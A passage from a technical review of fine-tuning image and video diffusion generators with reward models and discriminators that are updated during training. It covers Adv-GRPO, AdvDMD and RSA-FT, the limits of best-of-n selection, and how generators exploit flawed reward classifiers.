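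For video, Liu, Zhan and colleagues used 500 clips from the stock-footage site Artgrid as references and replaced CLIP with ViCLIP, a similar model for video. They tuned the generator VideoCrafter2 with DPO on 5,000 prompts. Its total score on VBench, a benchmark of many aspects of video quality, rose from 80.44 to 81.38, and its FVD, the video counterpart of FID, improved from 1,022 to 983. VideoDPO, which scores clips with a large set of specialised vision models, reached 81.93 on VBench. The result is promising for so few references, but the classifier had only three clips per prompt to choose from.

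The safety experiment used many more references, 15,690 safe images, with an equal number of unsafe prompts for the other class. A measure of inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 51 to 17 on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, FID rose from 110.06 to 118.39 and CLIPScore fell from 0.698 to 0.591. These results don't support the claim by Liu, Zhan and colleagues that image quality and agreement with the text held up. Part of the fall in CLIPScore may be harmless, since a generator that refuses to draw what an unsafe prompt describes will match the prompt less well. But that doesn't explain the worse FID, which they measured against ordinary photographs. Selecting the best of ten reduced the measure of inappropriate content less, to 34, but also lowered CLIPScore less, to 0.659.

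### Why selection limits exploitation

Picking the best of $n$ samples can make any kind of image at most $n$ times as common, because the generator has to produce it in at least one of the $n$ attempts. Suppose a flawed classifier gives its highest score to a strange texture that appears in one image out of 1,000. If users see the best of ten, they get the texture about 1% of the time. A policy gradient has no such limit, so without a KL penalty the texture could end up in every image. Video generators trained on fixed rewards have collapsed in this way.

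The limit also applies to the total change. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the known bound on how far selection can move the output from the original distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For ten samples this is 1.40, whatever the classifier rewards. Even a thousand samples allow only 5.91.

Fine-tuning on selected images weakens this protection if developers repeat it with the same classifier. If each round taught the generator to reproduce the selected images exactly, the texture's share would be 1% after one round, 9.5% after two and 63% after three, because three rounds of choosing the best of ten amount to choosing the best of 1,000. Retraining the classifier between rounds can interrupt this growth by lowering the texture's score. DPO also weakens the protection. It pushes the generator away from the losing images as well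 as toward the selected ones, so it can move the generator beyond the distribution of the selected images even in one round.

Selection gives much less protection against flaws that are already common. In the earlier example with three types of image, photographs make up 20% of the output and get the highest score. The best of three samples would be a photograph 49% of the time, close to the 50% among the references, but the best of ten would be a photograph 89% of the time. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of loss of variety when they generated ImageNet images and kept those that a classifier scored highest. The selected images became less varied as the number of candidates grew. They call this verifier hacking and attribute it partly to scoring images one at a time. To reduce the overfitting,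 they also tried a search that changes the starting noise only a little at each step.

Developers can reduce the risk by not always taking the top-scoring image. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer rule that usually picks high-scoring samples but sometimes picks others. This rule reduces the effect of errors in the reward but also gives up some of the real improvement, so always taking the top-scoring sample is better when the reward is accurate.

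The same limit that protects against exploitation also restricts what selection can achieve. If a generator draws readable lettering in one image out of 1,000, ten samples will include a readable one only 1% of the time, however good the classifier is. Fine-tuning can make such images common. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three rounds of DPO raised ImageReward by 0.28, compared with 0.11 for selection alone. Selection also requires the generator to make ten images for every one it delivers to a user.

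## Updating the discriminator while the image generator trains

GAN-RM keeps each classifier fixed for a round of fine-tuning and replaces it before the next, while Adv-GRPO retrains its reward model during the run, on images the generator has just made. Mao and colleagues released Adv-GRPO in November 2025 and published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They argue that a generator can't easily exploit a reward model that keeps learning from good reference images, and that such a reward also improves the images overall. Adv-GRPO refers to three set-ups, only two of which train a discriminator.

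### One training step

The generator is Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). The references come from Qwen-Image, which makes eight images for each training prompt in advance. Training then repeats four steps:

1. For each prompt in the batch, SD3 generates 16 images, using 10 denoising steps with added randomness, as in Flow-GRPO.
2. The reward model scores the images, and GRPO converts the 16 scores into advantages.
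3. A GRPO step updates SD3 with these advantages.
4. The reward model trains as a classifier, with references as positive examples and the new images as negative ones.

All variants share the first three steps. The two variants with a discriminator run the fourth step on different schedules, and the text-rendering variant omits it.

The GRPO update uses only two of the ten denoising steps, drawn at random from the noisier half of the schedule. This saves computation, but the late steps, which settle fine detail, are not trained directly. They change only because all the steps use the same network.

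Most of that network also stays fixed. Mao and colleagues use LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share an inner dimension $r$, here 32. With $\alpha = 64$, the correction counts double. The main settings, from the paper and its supplement, are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
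| Images per prompt | 16 |
| Denoising steps | 10, with updates to 2 |
| Guidance scale | 4.5, in training and evaluation |
| Generator learning rate | $3\times10^{-4}$ |
| PickScore learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| DINO head learning rate | $1\times10^{-4}$ |
| Length of training | about 1,000 steps |
| Number format | bfloat16 |
| Hardware | 8 H100 graphics cards |

The published objective includes a KL penalty that measures how far the generator has moved from the version that produced the current batch, not from the original SD3. On the first update from a new batch, the generator is still identical to that version, so the penalty has no effect. Mao and colleagues present Adv-GRPO as an alternative to KL regularisation, and a reimplementation could reasonably start with the KL coefficient at zero.

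### PickScore as a discriminator

Only the first variant starts with a reward model trained on human preferences. That model, PickScore, already takes a prompt and an image and returns a score. Mao and colleagues retrain only the last two layers of its image encoder, using the same cross-entropy loss as GAN-RM's classifier.

This loss needs values between 0 and 1, but PickScore usually scores these images around 22, so an implementation has to rescale the scores. The paper's equations don't specify how. A plain sigmoid would fail because it maps 22 to almost exactly 1, which leaves almost no gradient for the references. An implementation could instead divide the scores by a constant slightly above the highest possible score.

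The fourth training step doesn't always run in this variant. PickScore stays frozen until the generated images score higher on average than the references:

$$\bar r_{\mathrm{gen}} > \bar r_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Mao and colleagues treat a higher average score for generated images than for reference images as a sign of possible reward hacking. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference images average 22.4. While the generated images average 22.3, the generator trains with ordinary Flow-GRPO. When they reach 22.5, the discriminator is retrained, which lowers their scores and raises those of the reference images. Once the reference images have the higher average again, the discriminator is frozen and the generator trains against the new version.

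Because the rule uses the average score, it can miss exploitation that affects only some prompts. If the generator learned to score 24 on half of its prompts by over-saturating the colours, and scored 20 on the rest, its average would be 22 and the rule wouldn't trigger. The rule also can't distinguish exploitation from real improvement. A generator that surpassed Qwen-Image would also trigger retraining, and the scorer would then learn to give its better images lower scores.

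The supplement's reward curves raise another doubt about what the trigger detects. They track PickScore, text accuracy and DINO similarity, and Mao and colleagues report that the generated images outscore the Qwen-Image references throughout training. If this holds for PickScore, the condition for retraining was already met at the first step, before SD3 could have learned to exploit the reward. The trigger would then be detecting that PickScore gives Qwen-Image's pictures low scores, which would fit Mao and colleagues' observation that existing reward models score many high-quality references low. Retraining would also begin immediately, making the rule less selective than it looks.

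The curves probably don't show the retrained discriminator's own score. A working discriminator scores references higher on average, so it would have failed if the generator's outputs scored above them for a whole run.

### A small head on frozen DINO features

The second variant has no preference model in it. DINOv2 turns an image into one vector that summarises the whole picture and many vectors for small patches of it. DINOv2 stays frozen, and the only part that trains is a classification head $h$, which turns any of these vectors into a score. The reward is

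$$R(x) = 0.7\,h(f_{\mathrm{whole}}) + 0.3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}h(f_j)$$

where $S$ is a random selection of $n$ patches. The whole-image score is meant to capture content and structure, and the patch scores texture and detail.

The head trains with a hinge loss on the whole-image vectors,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{whole}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\max(0,\,1-h(f^r_{\mathrm{whole}}))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\max(0,\,1+h(f^g_{\mathrm{whole}}))\big]$$

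and with the same loss averaged over the selected patches. Here $x_r$ is a reference and $x_g$ a generated image. The total is 0.7 times the whole-image loss plus 0.3 times the patch loss.

Take one reference and one generated image, with two patches each and invented scores:

| Image | Whole | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Generated | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.1 |

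The whole-image losses are 0.4 for the reference and 0.7 for the generated image, which add up to 1.1. The reference's first patch scores above 1 and the generated image's first patch scores below −1, so both have zero loss. The second patches have losses of 0.6 for the reference and 1.1 for the generated image. Averaging over the two patches in each image gives 0.3 and 0.55, which add up to 0.85. The total loss is $0.7\times1.1 + 0.3\times0.85 = 1.025$.

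The generated image's reward is $0.7\times(-0.3)+0.3\times(-0.7) = -0.42$. Because the patches are chosen at random, two identical images could receive slightly different rewards.

The discriminator head trains continuously, with ten updates for every generator update. This brings it closer to the optimal classifier that the theory assumes, but also gives it more opportunity to memorise its reference examples.

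Mao and colleagues also replaced DINO with SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text. In their set-up SigLIP supplies only a whole-image vector, so there is no patch term. The supplement shows samples from the SigLIP-trained generator that look better than SD3's, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on something specific to DINO, but the supplement gives no scores for these samples.

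### Text rendering without a trained discriminator

For text rendering, the main reward is how accurately an optical character recognition (OCR) program reads the requested words in the image. Mao and colleagues say that rule-based rewards like this are unsuitable for adversarial training because they are deterministic and non-differentiable, but the more basic obstacle is that a fixed rule has no weights to retrain.

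The third variant therefore adds a second reward and leaves both fixed:

$$R(x_g,c) = \lambda\,R_{\mathrm{OCR}}(x_g,c) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x_g,x_r)$$

The second term is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the generated image and a reference. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. An ugly sign with perfect spelling might score 1.0 for text and 0.6 for similarity, which gives a reward of 0.80. An attractive sign with one wrong letter might score 0.8 and 0.9, which gives 0.85, so GRPO would favour it, even though the ugly sign would score higher on the OCR reward alone.

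This variant uses references but has no adversarial component, so its results are not evidence for updating a discriminator, although the paper reports them under the same name as the other two variants.

| Variant | Reward model | When it retrains | Starts from human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | PickScore | When generated images outscore references | Yes |
| DINO | New head on frozen DINOv2 | Ten updates per generator update | No |
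| Text rendering | OCR plus CLIP similarity | Never | No |

The last column describes only the reward models, not any preferences inherited through Qwen-Image's pictures.

### Automatic scores and controls

The table collects the paper's automatic results. In the Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO rows, the PickScore and text figures come from separate runs, each trained for the metric shown. Only the multi-reward run was trained for both.

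| Method | PickScore | Text accuracy | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3, untuned | 21.70 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 | – |
| Adv-GRPO, PickScore or text variant | 22.78 | 0.91 | – |
| Adv-GRPO, DINO variant | 21.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.60 | 0.68 | – |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 | – |
| Flow-GRPO, multi-reward | 21.60 | 0.91 | – |

Adv-GRPO's PickScore and text-rendering variants only match Flow-GRPO on the metric each one trains for. We shouldn't expect a method designed to prevent exploitation of PickScore to raise PickScore further. The evidence of a benefit comes from a human evaluation, in which the PickScore variant beat Flow-GRPO on image quality 70% of the time.

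The DINO variant improves text accuracy by 0.10 and GenEval by 0.08, although neither metric is in its reward. The training prompts contributed to these gains. Mao and colleagues used text-rendering prompts for the first result and GenEval prompts for the second, so the head compared SD3's attempts at each task with Qwen-Image's. For text, at least, the gain is much smaller than that from optimising the metric directly, with which Flow-GRPO reaches 0.91.

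Two of the controls look weak. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and reached a PickScore of 23.31 and a text accuracy of 0.92. That generator started from about the same text accuracy as SD3, so a KL penalty doesn't inevitably limit text accuracy to 0.80. Liu and colleagues also found that runs with the penalty need more training, and Mao and colleagues say the result is sensitive to the penalty's coefficient. Their control may have stopped too early or used too large a penalty, so it doesn't show that an adversarial reward beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

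The multi-reward control trained one generator on PickScore and OCR together. Its PickScore ended slightly below untuned SD3's, which suggests that the OCR reward dominated. The control is compared with Adv-GRPO's PickScore of 22.78 and OCR score of 0.91, which come from two separate generators, each specialised for one goal.

### Fewer references and other styles

Mao and colleagues varied the size of the reference set for the DINO variant and measured DINO similarity, the cosine similarity between DINO's vectors for a generated image and a reference. Untuned SD3 scored 0.592. Training with 200, 500 and 1,000 references gave 0.621, 0.618 and 0.619, and the standard set gave 0.621. By this measure, 200 references are enough. But the discriminator also uses DINO's features, and a smaller set could make the images less varied or the lettering worse without lowering the average similarity. The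 full set of Qwen-Image pictures takes up about 60 GB, and according to the notes to the released code, training doesn't use all of it.

The same variant can teach a style. Mao and colleagues replaced the Qwen-Image references with anime pictures in one run and science-fiction pictures in another. In the published examples, SD3's images took on each style and kept their content, but the experiment included no measurements. The generator, DINO and the algorithm were the same in both runs, which illustrates how completely the references set the direction of training.

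### How much of the gain is imitation

Qwen-Image is a much stronger generator than SD3. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports GenEval scores of 0.87 for Qwen-Image and 0.61 for SD3. The DINO variant's rise to 0.69 closes about 30% of that gap, so the references are more than good enough to account for the improvement.

In the DINO variant, the generator can learn from the reward only to imitate the reference images. If the references had come from SD3 itself, an ideal discriminator would have had nothing to reward. The title *The Image as Its Own Reward* obscures this a little, because the reward comes from another model's images. In the PickScore variant, imitation of Qwen-Image isn't needed to explain the rise from 21.70 to 22.78, because Flow-GRPO reached the same PickScore without any references. Imitation could still explain why the images held up better to human judgement.

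For the DINO variant, supervised fine-tuning on the same references is the right control because it shows whether an updated discriminator extracts more from them than copying does. On text accuracy, the adversarial reward reaches 0.69, barely higher than the 0.68 from supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning lowers SD3's PickScore by 0.10, while the DINO variant raises it by 0.20. People also preferred the DINO variant to the supervised one more than 70% of the time for both aesthetics and quality. This is evidence that the adversarial method does more than supervised copying, but some of the difference may come from colour. The supplement describes the DINO variant's images as more richly saturated, and preference models are known to reward saturated colour. There is also no supervised result for GenEval, where the DINO variant's gain is clearest.

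Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report a fuller set of controls in *FAIL*. They explicitly describe this kind of fine-tuning as imitation learning, with a stronger generator as the expert. They fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, using 13,000 images from Nano Banana Pro as references, one for each prompt. Every method in the comparison learns from the same images. UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench measure how well images follow the prompt.

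| Method | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Frozen reward model, 50 steps | 55.81 | 78.68 | 8.03 |
| Online DPO, 400 steps | 62.83 | 84.25 | 10.73 |
| Updated discriminator, 400 steps | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 |

The frozen reward model is effectively a frozen discriminator, because it learned to separate expert images from the generator's. Both this model and the updated discriminator in the table are used with a policy gradient, which makes the method in the last row the most similar to Adv-GRPO. DPG-Bench is the fairer of the two prompt-following tests, because some of the training prompts came from UniGen-Bench's training split.

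Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's images gains 3.60 points on DPG-Bench, a little under half of the 7.85 points gained with the updated discriminator. Online DPO, which has no discriminator, obtains 96% of the updated discriminator's gain by treating the expert's image as the winner and the generator's current images as losers. Most of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to come from training on the generator's own current mistakes.

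The discriminator plausibly adds a further, smaller benefit. DPO treats every image from the generator as a loser, even an excellent one, whereas a discriminator can give a good image a high score. Ma, Li and colleagues offer this as one reason for their method's lead. Updating the discriminator also matters. With a frozen reward model, the generator did worse than supervised fine-tuning after only 50 steps. When they followed the reward's gradient instead of using a policy gradient, the generator scored 80.35 on DPG-Bench after 400 steps with the frozen reward model and 84.14 with the updated one.

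The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of updating the discriminator, because FAIL also includes other aids. Its generator starts with supervised training on the expert images, and each later batch mixes in one expert image for every three generated ones. Its discriminator trains for 25 steps before the generator starts to change, and it takes both the prompt and the image as input, which Adv-GRPO's DINO head can't do. The better prompt-following scores may depend on the discriminator's access to the prompt.

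Language models show a similar pattern. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO and a discriminator updated during training to make small models imitate GPT-5-Chat. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's behaviour. Adv-GRPO also does this, though its paper leaves the point implicit. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after supervised training on the teacher's answers and 50.8 with the discriminator, while GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

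In the 14-billion-parameter version, the supervised student shared more short word sequences with the teacher but received lower scores. Chi and colleagues conclude that supervised copying picks up local phrasing, while the adversarial reward teaches more of the teacher's overall manner. When they froze the discriminator, the student was exploiting it after about 300 steps with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the run with an updated discriminator remained stable for thousands of steps. This experiment used text rather than images, but it compares the same kind of discriminator with and without updates, a comparison missing for Adv-GRPO's DINO variant.

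Imitating a stronger model can also confound a comparison without anyone noticing. AdvDMD uses Adv-GRPO's image-caption pairs to train a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that needs 4 denoising steps. It combines a discriminator reward with distillation from the original 40-step model. The rewards were unstable and poorly calibrated early in training, so Wang and colleagues relied mainly on the distillation loss at first and added full GRPO updates later.

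The 4-step student scored 84.65 on DPG-Bench, slightly above the 84.55 of its teacher, the 40-step original. The gain is less surprising because the student's discriminator learned from images by Qwen-Image, which scores 88.32. The 84.65 also matches the score of the run that added HPS and CLIPScore to the reward. With the discriminator as the only reward, the score was 84.06, just below the original.

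The most direct way to remove the stronger teacher is to take the references from the generator's own base model. *DualHeads* (Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues, 2026) includes this option alongside references from Nano Banana. It trains two classifiers on the same frozen network. A reference head $D$ separates references from generated images, and a reward head $R$ learns which images for a prompt score higher on an outside measure, such as OCR accuracy. The generator maximises $\lambda_D D + \lambda_R R$. If the reference head is optimal, this is equivalent to maximising $R$ with a KL penalty toward the references, weighted by $\lambda_D/\lambda_R$.

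If the reference images come from the base model, they demonstrate no ability that the base model lacks, so any improvement must come from the reward head. Adv-GRPO's PickScore variant uses one network both to preserve what PickScore learned about human preferences and to recognise Qwen-Image's images, so we can't separate the effects of these two functions in its results.

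## Using the discriminator as a reward or following its gradient

Adv-GRPO's discriminator gives the generator one number for each image. It could also give a direction for every pixel, which is what the generator in an ordinary adversarial network learns from. If $x$ is the finished image and $\theta$ the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

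The discriminator provides the factor $\partial R/\partial x$, which contains these directions. DRaFT follows this kind of gradient using preference models. GRPO uses the scores of random variations instead of computing the gradient.

### Samples, memory and tiny flaws

Random variation is a noisy way to find a direction. Suppose the score is roughly linear near an image, with gradient $g$ over the $d$ numbers in its latent. If training adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the latent and weights each noise vector by the change in score, the estimate from $n$ samples is

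$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g\cdot\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

The estimate's average is the gradient $g$, but the expected squared length of its error is $(d+1)/n$ times that of $g$, where $d$ is the number of values in the latent and $n$ is the number of samples. Stable Diffusion 3.5's latent has 65,536 values at 512 × 512 pixels, so with 16 samples the error is typically 64 times as long as $g$. Differentiation gives $g$ exactly from one image.

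The gap is much smaller in practice, because errors from many prompts partly cancel out. On FLUX, *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which introduced SRPO, reports visible changes within 30 training steps when following the gradient and after more than 100 with GRPO. GRPO also needs a group of images for each prompt, while SRPO needs one. But some of this inefficiency is specific to Flow-GRPO. DiffusionNFT also uses only scores, but builds them into ordinary denoising training. In their survey, Liu and colleagues put it at 25 times Flow-GRPO's efficiency.

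GRPO needs less memory than following the discriminator's gradient. As *ReDiF* (2025) explains, following the gradient means storing or recomputing the intermediate results of every denoising step it passes through, while a policy gradient can handle one step at a time. *LeanGRPO* (2026) found that standard GRPO used the same memory however many steps it trained, but a version of GRPO that kept the intermediate results of several steps ran out of memory at the sixth step in one test.

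Gradient methods therefore take shortcuts, which *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) summarises. ReFL predicts the finished image in a single step and differentiates only that prediction, while Adjoint Matching computes the gradient using less memory. DRaFT differentiates only the last few steps, so the earliest steps get no direct credit.

Following the gradient also exposes the generator to tiny flaws in the classifier. Take an image with a single adjustable number $x$ and the score

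$$R(x) = x + 0.05\sin(1000x)$$

Suppose the discriminator's score is $x + 0.05\sin(1000x)$, where the sine term is a small ripple. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.05, but the slope is $1 + 50\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −49 to 51. A generator that follows the slope at one point learns almost entirely from the ripple. If training compares scores at random points spread around $x$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ripple cancels out and the average slope is 1. Averaging the exact slope over the same points would also give 1, so the protection comes from the random noise, not from withholding the gradient.

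Noise removes only those flaws in the reward that are narrower than the noise's spread. Over-saturated colour raises HPS scores across a wide range of images, so GRPO can find and exploit this flaw without the reward model's gradient. *ReDiF* describes policy gradients as less exposed to such exploitation but not immune.

### GRPO as a random search for the gradient

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), by Meituan's LongCat team, shows that GRPO on a flow-matching model estimates the same gradient it never computes. Each random denoising step draws

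$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the centre that the network sets and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The gradient of the step's log-probability with respect to the centre is $\epsilon/(\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t})$. With the team's noise schedule, $\sigma_t=\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, raising the velocity $v_\theta$ by one unit moves the centre by $-\frac{3}{2}\Delta t$. Multiplying these two factors by the advantage $A$ gives

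$$-\frac{3}{2}\,A\,\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}\;\epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta$$

The square root depends only on the noise level and the step size. It nearly vanishes at high noise, so the team divides it out to give all steps updates of similar size. This leaves $-\frac{3}{2}A\,\epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta$. Direct differentiation would give $\frac{dR}{dv_\theta}\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta$, so GRPO uses $-\frac{3}{2}A\,\epsilon$ as its estimate of the reward gradient.

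For example, the four bicycle images had advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Suppose the noise added to one number in their latents was 0.8, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.9. The products of noise and advantage average 0.56, which suggests a larger value at that position goes with a higher reward. The update therefore lowers the velocity there, and the number rises because the sampler moves against the velocity.

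The LongCat team used this result to make the search less noisy. All videos in a group share their starting noise, and random noise is added at only one denoising step, chosen from the first 6 of 16. Any difference in reward must come from the noise in that step. The team also divides each advantage by the largest standard deviation in any group, so groups with nearly equal scores produce small updates.

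LongCat-Video's rewards come from preference models, but the derivation does not depend on the source of the score, so it also applies to a discriminator. The derivation is an approximation, however. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) analyses a related method and shows that random search estimates the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the score averaged over the added noise. GRPO's normalisation also changes the relative weight of different groups. After the first update from a batch, probability ratios and clipping can move GRPO further from this gradient.

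### Does using only the score prevent adversarial instability?

Ye and colleagues argue that their video method, SHIFT, avoids the instability of adversarial networks by using only the discriminator's score. They attribute this instability to coupled, gradient-based optimisation and cite *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016). But that paper attributes the instability more broadly to two models that each minimise their own loss while depending on each other, which can make ordinary optimisation methods oscillate or collapse. The discriminator also soon learns to lower its scores in whatever direction the generator has moved.

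A small example shows that oscillation doesn't require passing the gradient. Suppose every reference is at 0 on a line, the generator's output is at $x$, and the discriminator gives position $y$ the score $wy$. Following the gradient changes $x$ in proportion to $w$, while the discriminator lowers the generator's score by changing $w$ in proportion to $-x$. The two values circle around $x=0$ and $w=0$ instead of settling there. With a learning rate of 0.1 and simultaneous updates, they are 64% further from that point after 100 steps than at the start.

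Now suppose the generator receives only scores for random variations of $x$. Its average update is still proportional to $w$, so it circles in the same way, with added noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make this worse because it removes the size of $w$ from the update, so the generator takes full-sized steps even when the discriminator's scores barely differ.

Researchers who train language models with adversarial scores guard against the same problems. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes mode cycling, in which the generator switches back and forth between kinds of output, and discriminators that forget earlier outputs. It trains the discriminator on a mix of recent and older samples to reduce both problems, and pauses this training when the discriminator is accurate enough. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*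 (2025) warns that a discriminator can also be trained too little, since one discriminator update per generator update can leave the reward noisy and easy to exploit.

Using only the score does remove one source of instability. When the generator follows the gradient, the size of its update depends on how steep the discriminator is. *Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) says that the gradient of the usual generator loss, $-\log D$, explodes as $D$ approaches zero. This is not quite right for a discriminator that ends in a sigmoid. If $\ell$ is its logit, the gradient is

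$$\nabla_x(-\log D) = -(1-D)\,\nabla_x\ell$$

The division by $D$ cancels out, so the gradient can explode only if the logit is very steep. A discriminator that separates two collections sharply may well be that steep. GRPO would convert the same scores into advantages of ordinary size and clip the later updates. Ye and colleagues' claim is therefore partly right. Using only scores protects the generator from steep slopes, but the discriminator still changes in response to the generator.

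### RSA-FT: training on the worst score nearby

Another option is to keep the gradient and make the reward less steep. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image greatly raise a classifier's score without improving the picture. They expected a reward model to be least reliable where its score changes sharply, and measured sharpness as the largest fall in the score $r$ within a small distance $\rho$:

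$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\Big]$$

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT, using HPSv2 as the reward. During training, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This fits their hypothesis but doesn't establish a cause, since any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated.

Their method, RSA-FT, trains the generator on approximately the worst score nearby. Each training step has four parts:

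1. Generate an image and compute the gradient of the reward with respect to its pixels.
2. Find the small change $\delta$ to the image that lowers the reward fastest.
3. Find the small change $\varepsilon$ to the generator's weights that lowers the reward fastest.
4. Apply both changes, compute the reward gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r\big(x_0(\theta+\varepsilon)+\delta\big)\big]$$

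The reward model needs no retraining, but each step takes extra gradient calculations. Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four gradient methods. The table gives scores with and without RSA-FT, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts from HPSv2's benchmark.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
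| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

The last two ImageReward results come from the paper's ablation. The main table instead lists 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune, but the paper's text gives the same DRTune score as the ablation.

AlignProp shows the clearest sign of reward hacking. Used alone, it raised HPSv2.1 but lowered PickScore below the untuned model's, whereas adding RSA-FT raised both scores. But the seven-point rise in HPSv2.1 suggests that RSA-FT did more than prevent exploitation. If AlignProp had simply been exploiting HPSv2, flattening the reward should have lowered that score or left it about the same. Part of the gain probably comes from easier optimisation.

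The effect is much smaller on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33, and adding RSA-FT brought it to 22.41. Using only one of the two kinds of perturbation doesn't always help. With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, either one alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. Participants in a 17-person study preferred the images made with RSA-FT, though Kim and Sim say the study was too small to be conclusive.

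All of these rewards were frozen preference models, so the results don't show whether flattening stabilises an updated discriminator. The closest evidence comes from Beltran-Velez and colleagues, whose discriminator was also frozen. Adding a smoothing penalty to it prevented collapse when the reward had a large weight.

### AdvDMD: one discriminator used both ways

AdvDMD follows its discriminator's gradient and also uses its score in GRPO. It builds on distribution matching distillation, or DMD, which trains a student to make images in a few denoising steps that match those of a slower teacher. The student makes an image and the algorithm adds noise to it. Two diffusion models then estimate how to change the noisy image to make it more probable. The teacher does this for the real distribution, and a "fake model", which keeps training on the student's images, does it for the student's own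 distribution. The student learns from the difference:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMD}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_{\mathrm{real}}(x_t,t)-s_{\mathrm{fake}}(x_t,t)\big)\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

Here $G_\theta(z)$ is the image the student makes from noise $z$, and $s_{\mathrm{real}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{fake}}$ are the two estimated directions. Each is the gradient of a log-probability, so their difference is the gradient of $\log(p_{\mathrm{real}}/p_{\mathrm{fake}})$. This log-ratio is the ideal discriminator's logit, so DMD already follows the gradient of an ideal discriminator without training one.

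DMD2 adds an actual discriminator, which learns from reference images and can correct errors in the teacher's estimates. The student follows the gradient of $-\log D$. Wang and colleagues kept this term in AdvDMD and added GRPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMD}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}$$

The discriminator works on noisy latents, so they don't have to be decoded to pixels. Small convolutional heads take features from several layers of the fake model and output probabilities that the latent came from a reference. The average of these probabilities is both $D$ and the GRPO reward. Unlike Adv-GRPO's DINO head, this discriminator also receives the prompt.

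The discriminator can judge noisy latents, so it can score every denoising step. Ordinary GRPO gives every step the same advantage, calculated from the finished image. AdvDMD calculates a separate advantage at each step by comparing the 32 samples in a group. This is more informative but doesn't isolate what each step contributed. Suppose a sample scores 0.20 after the second step, when the group averages 0.40, and 0.45 after the third, when the group averages 0.50. The third step closed most of the gap, but its advantage is still negative because the sample remains below average.

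DMD normally generates its training samples deterministically, but GRPO needs random sampling. AdvDMD uses random sampling for both, so both losses use the same samples. GRPO updates are less frequent than DMD updates early in training, when the rewards are still unreliable.

The main results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image are below.

| Generator and method | Steps | DPG-Bench | GenEval |
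|---|---|---|---|
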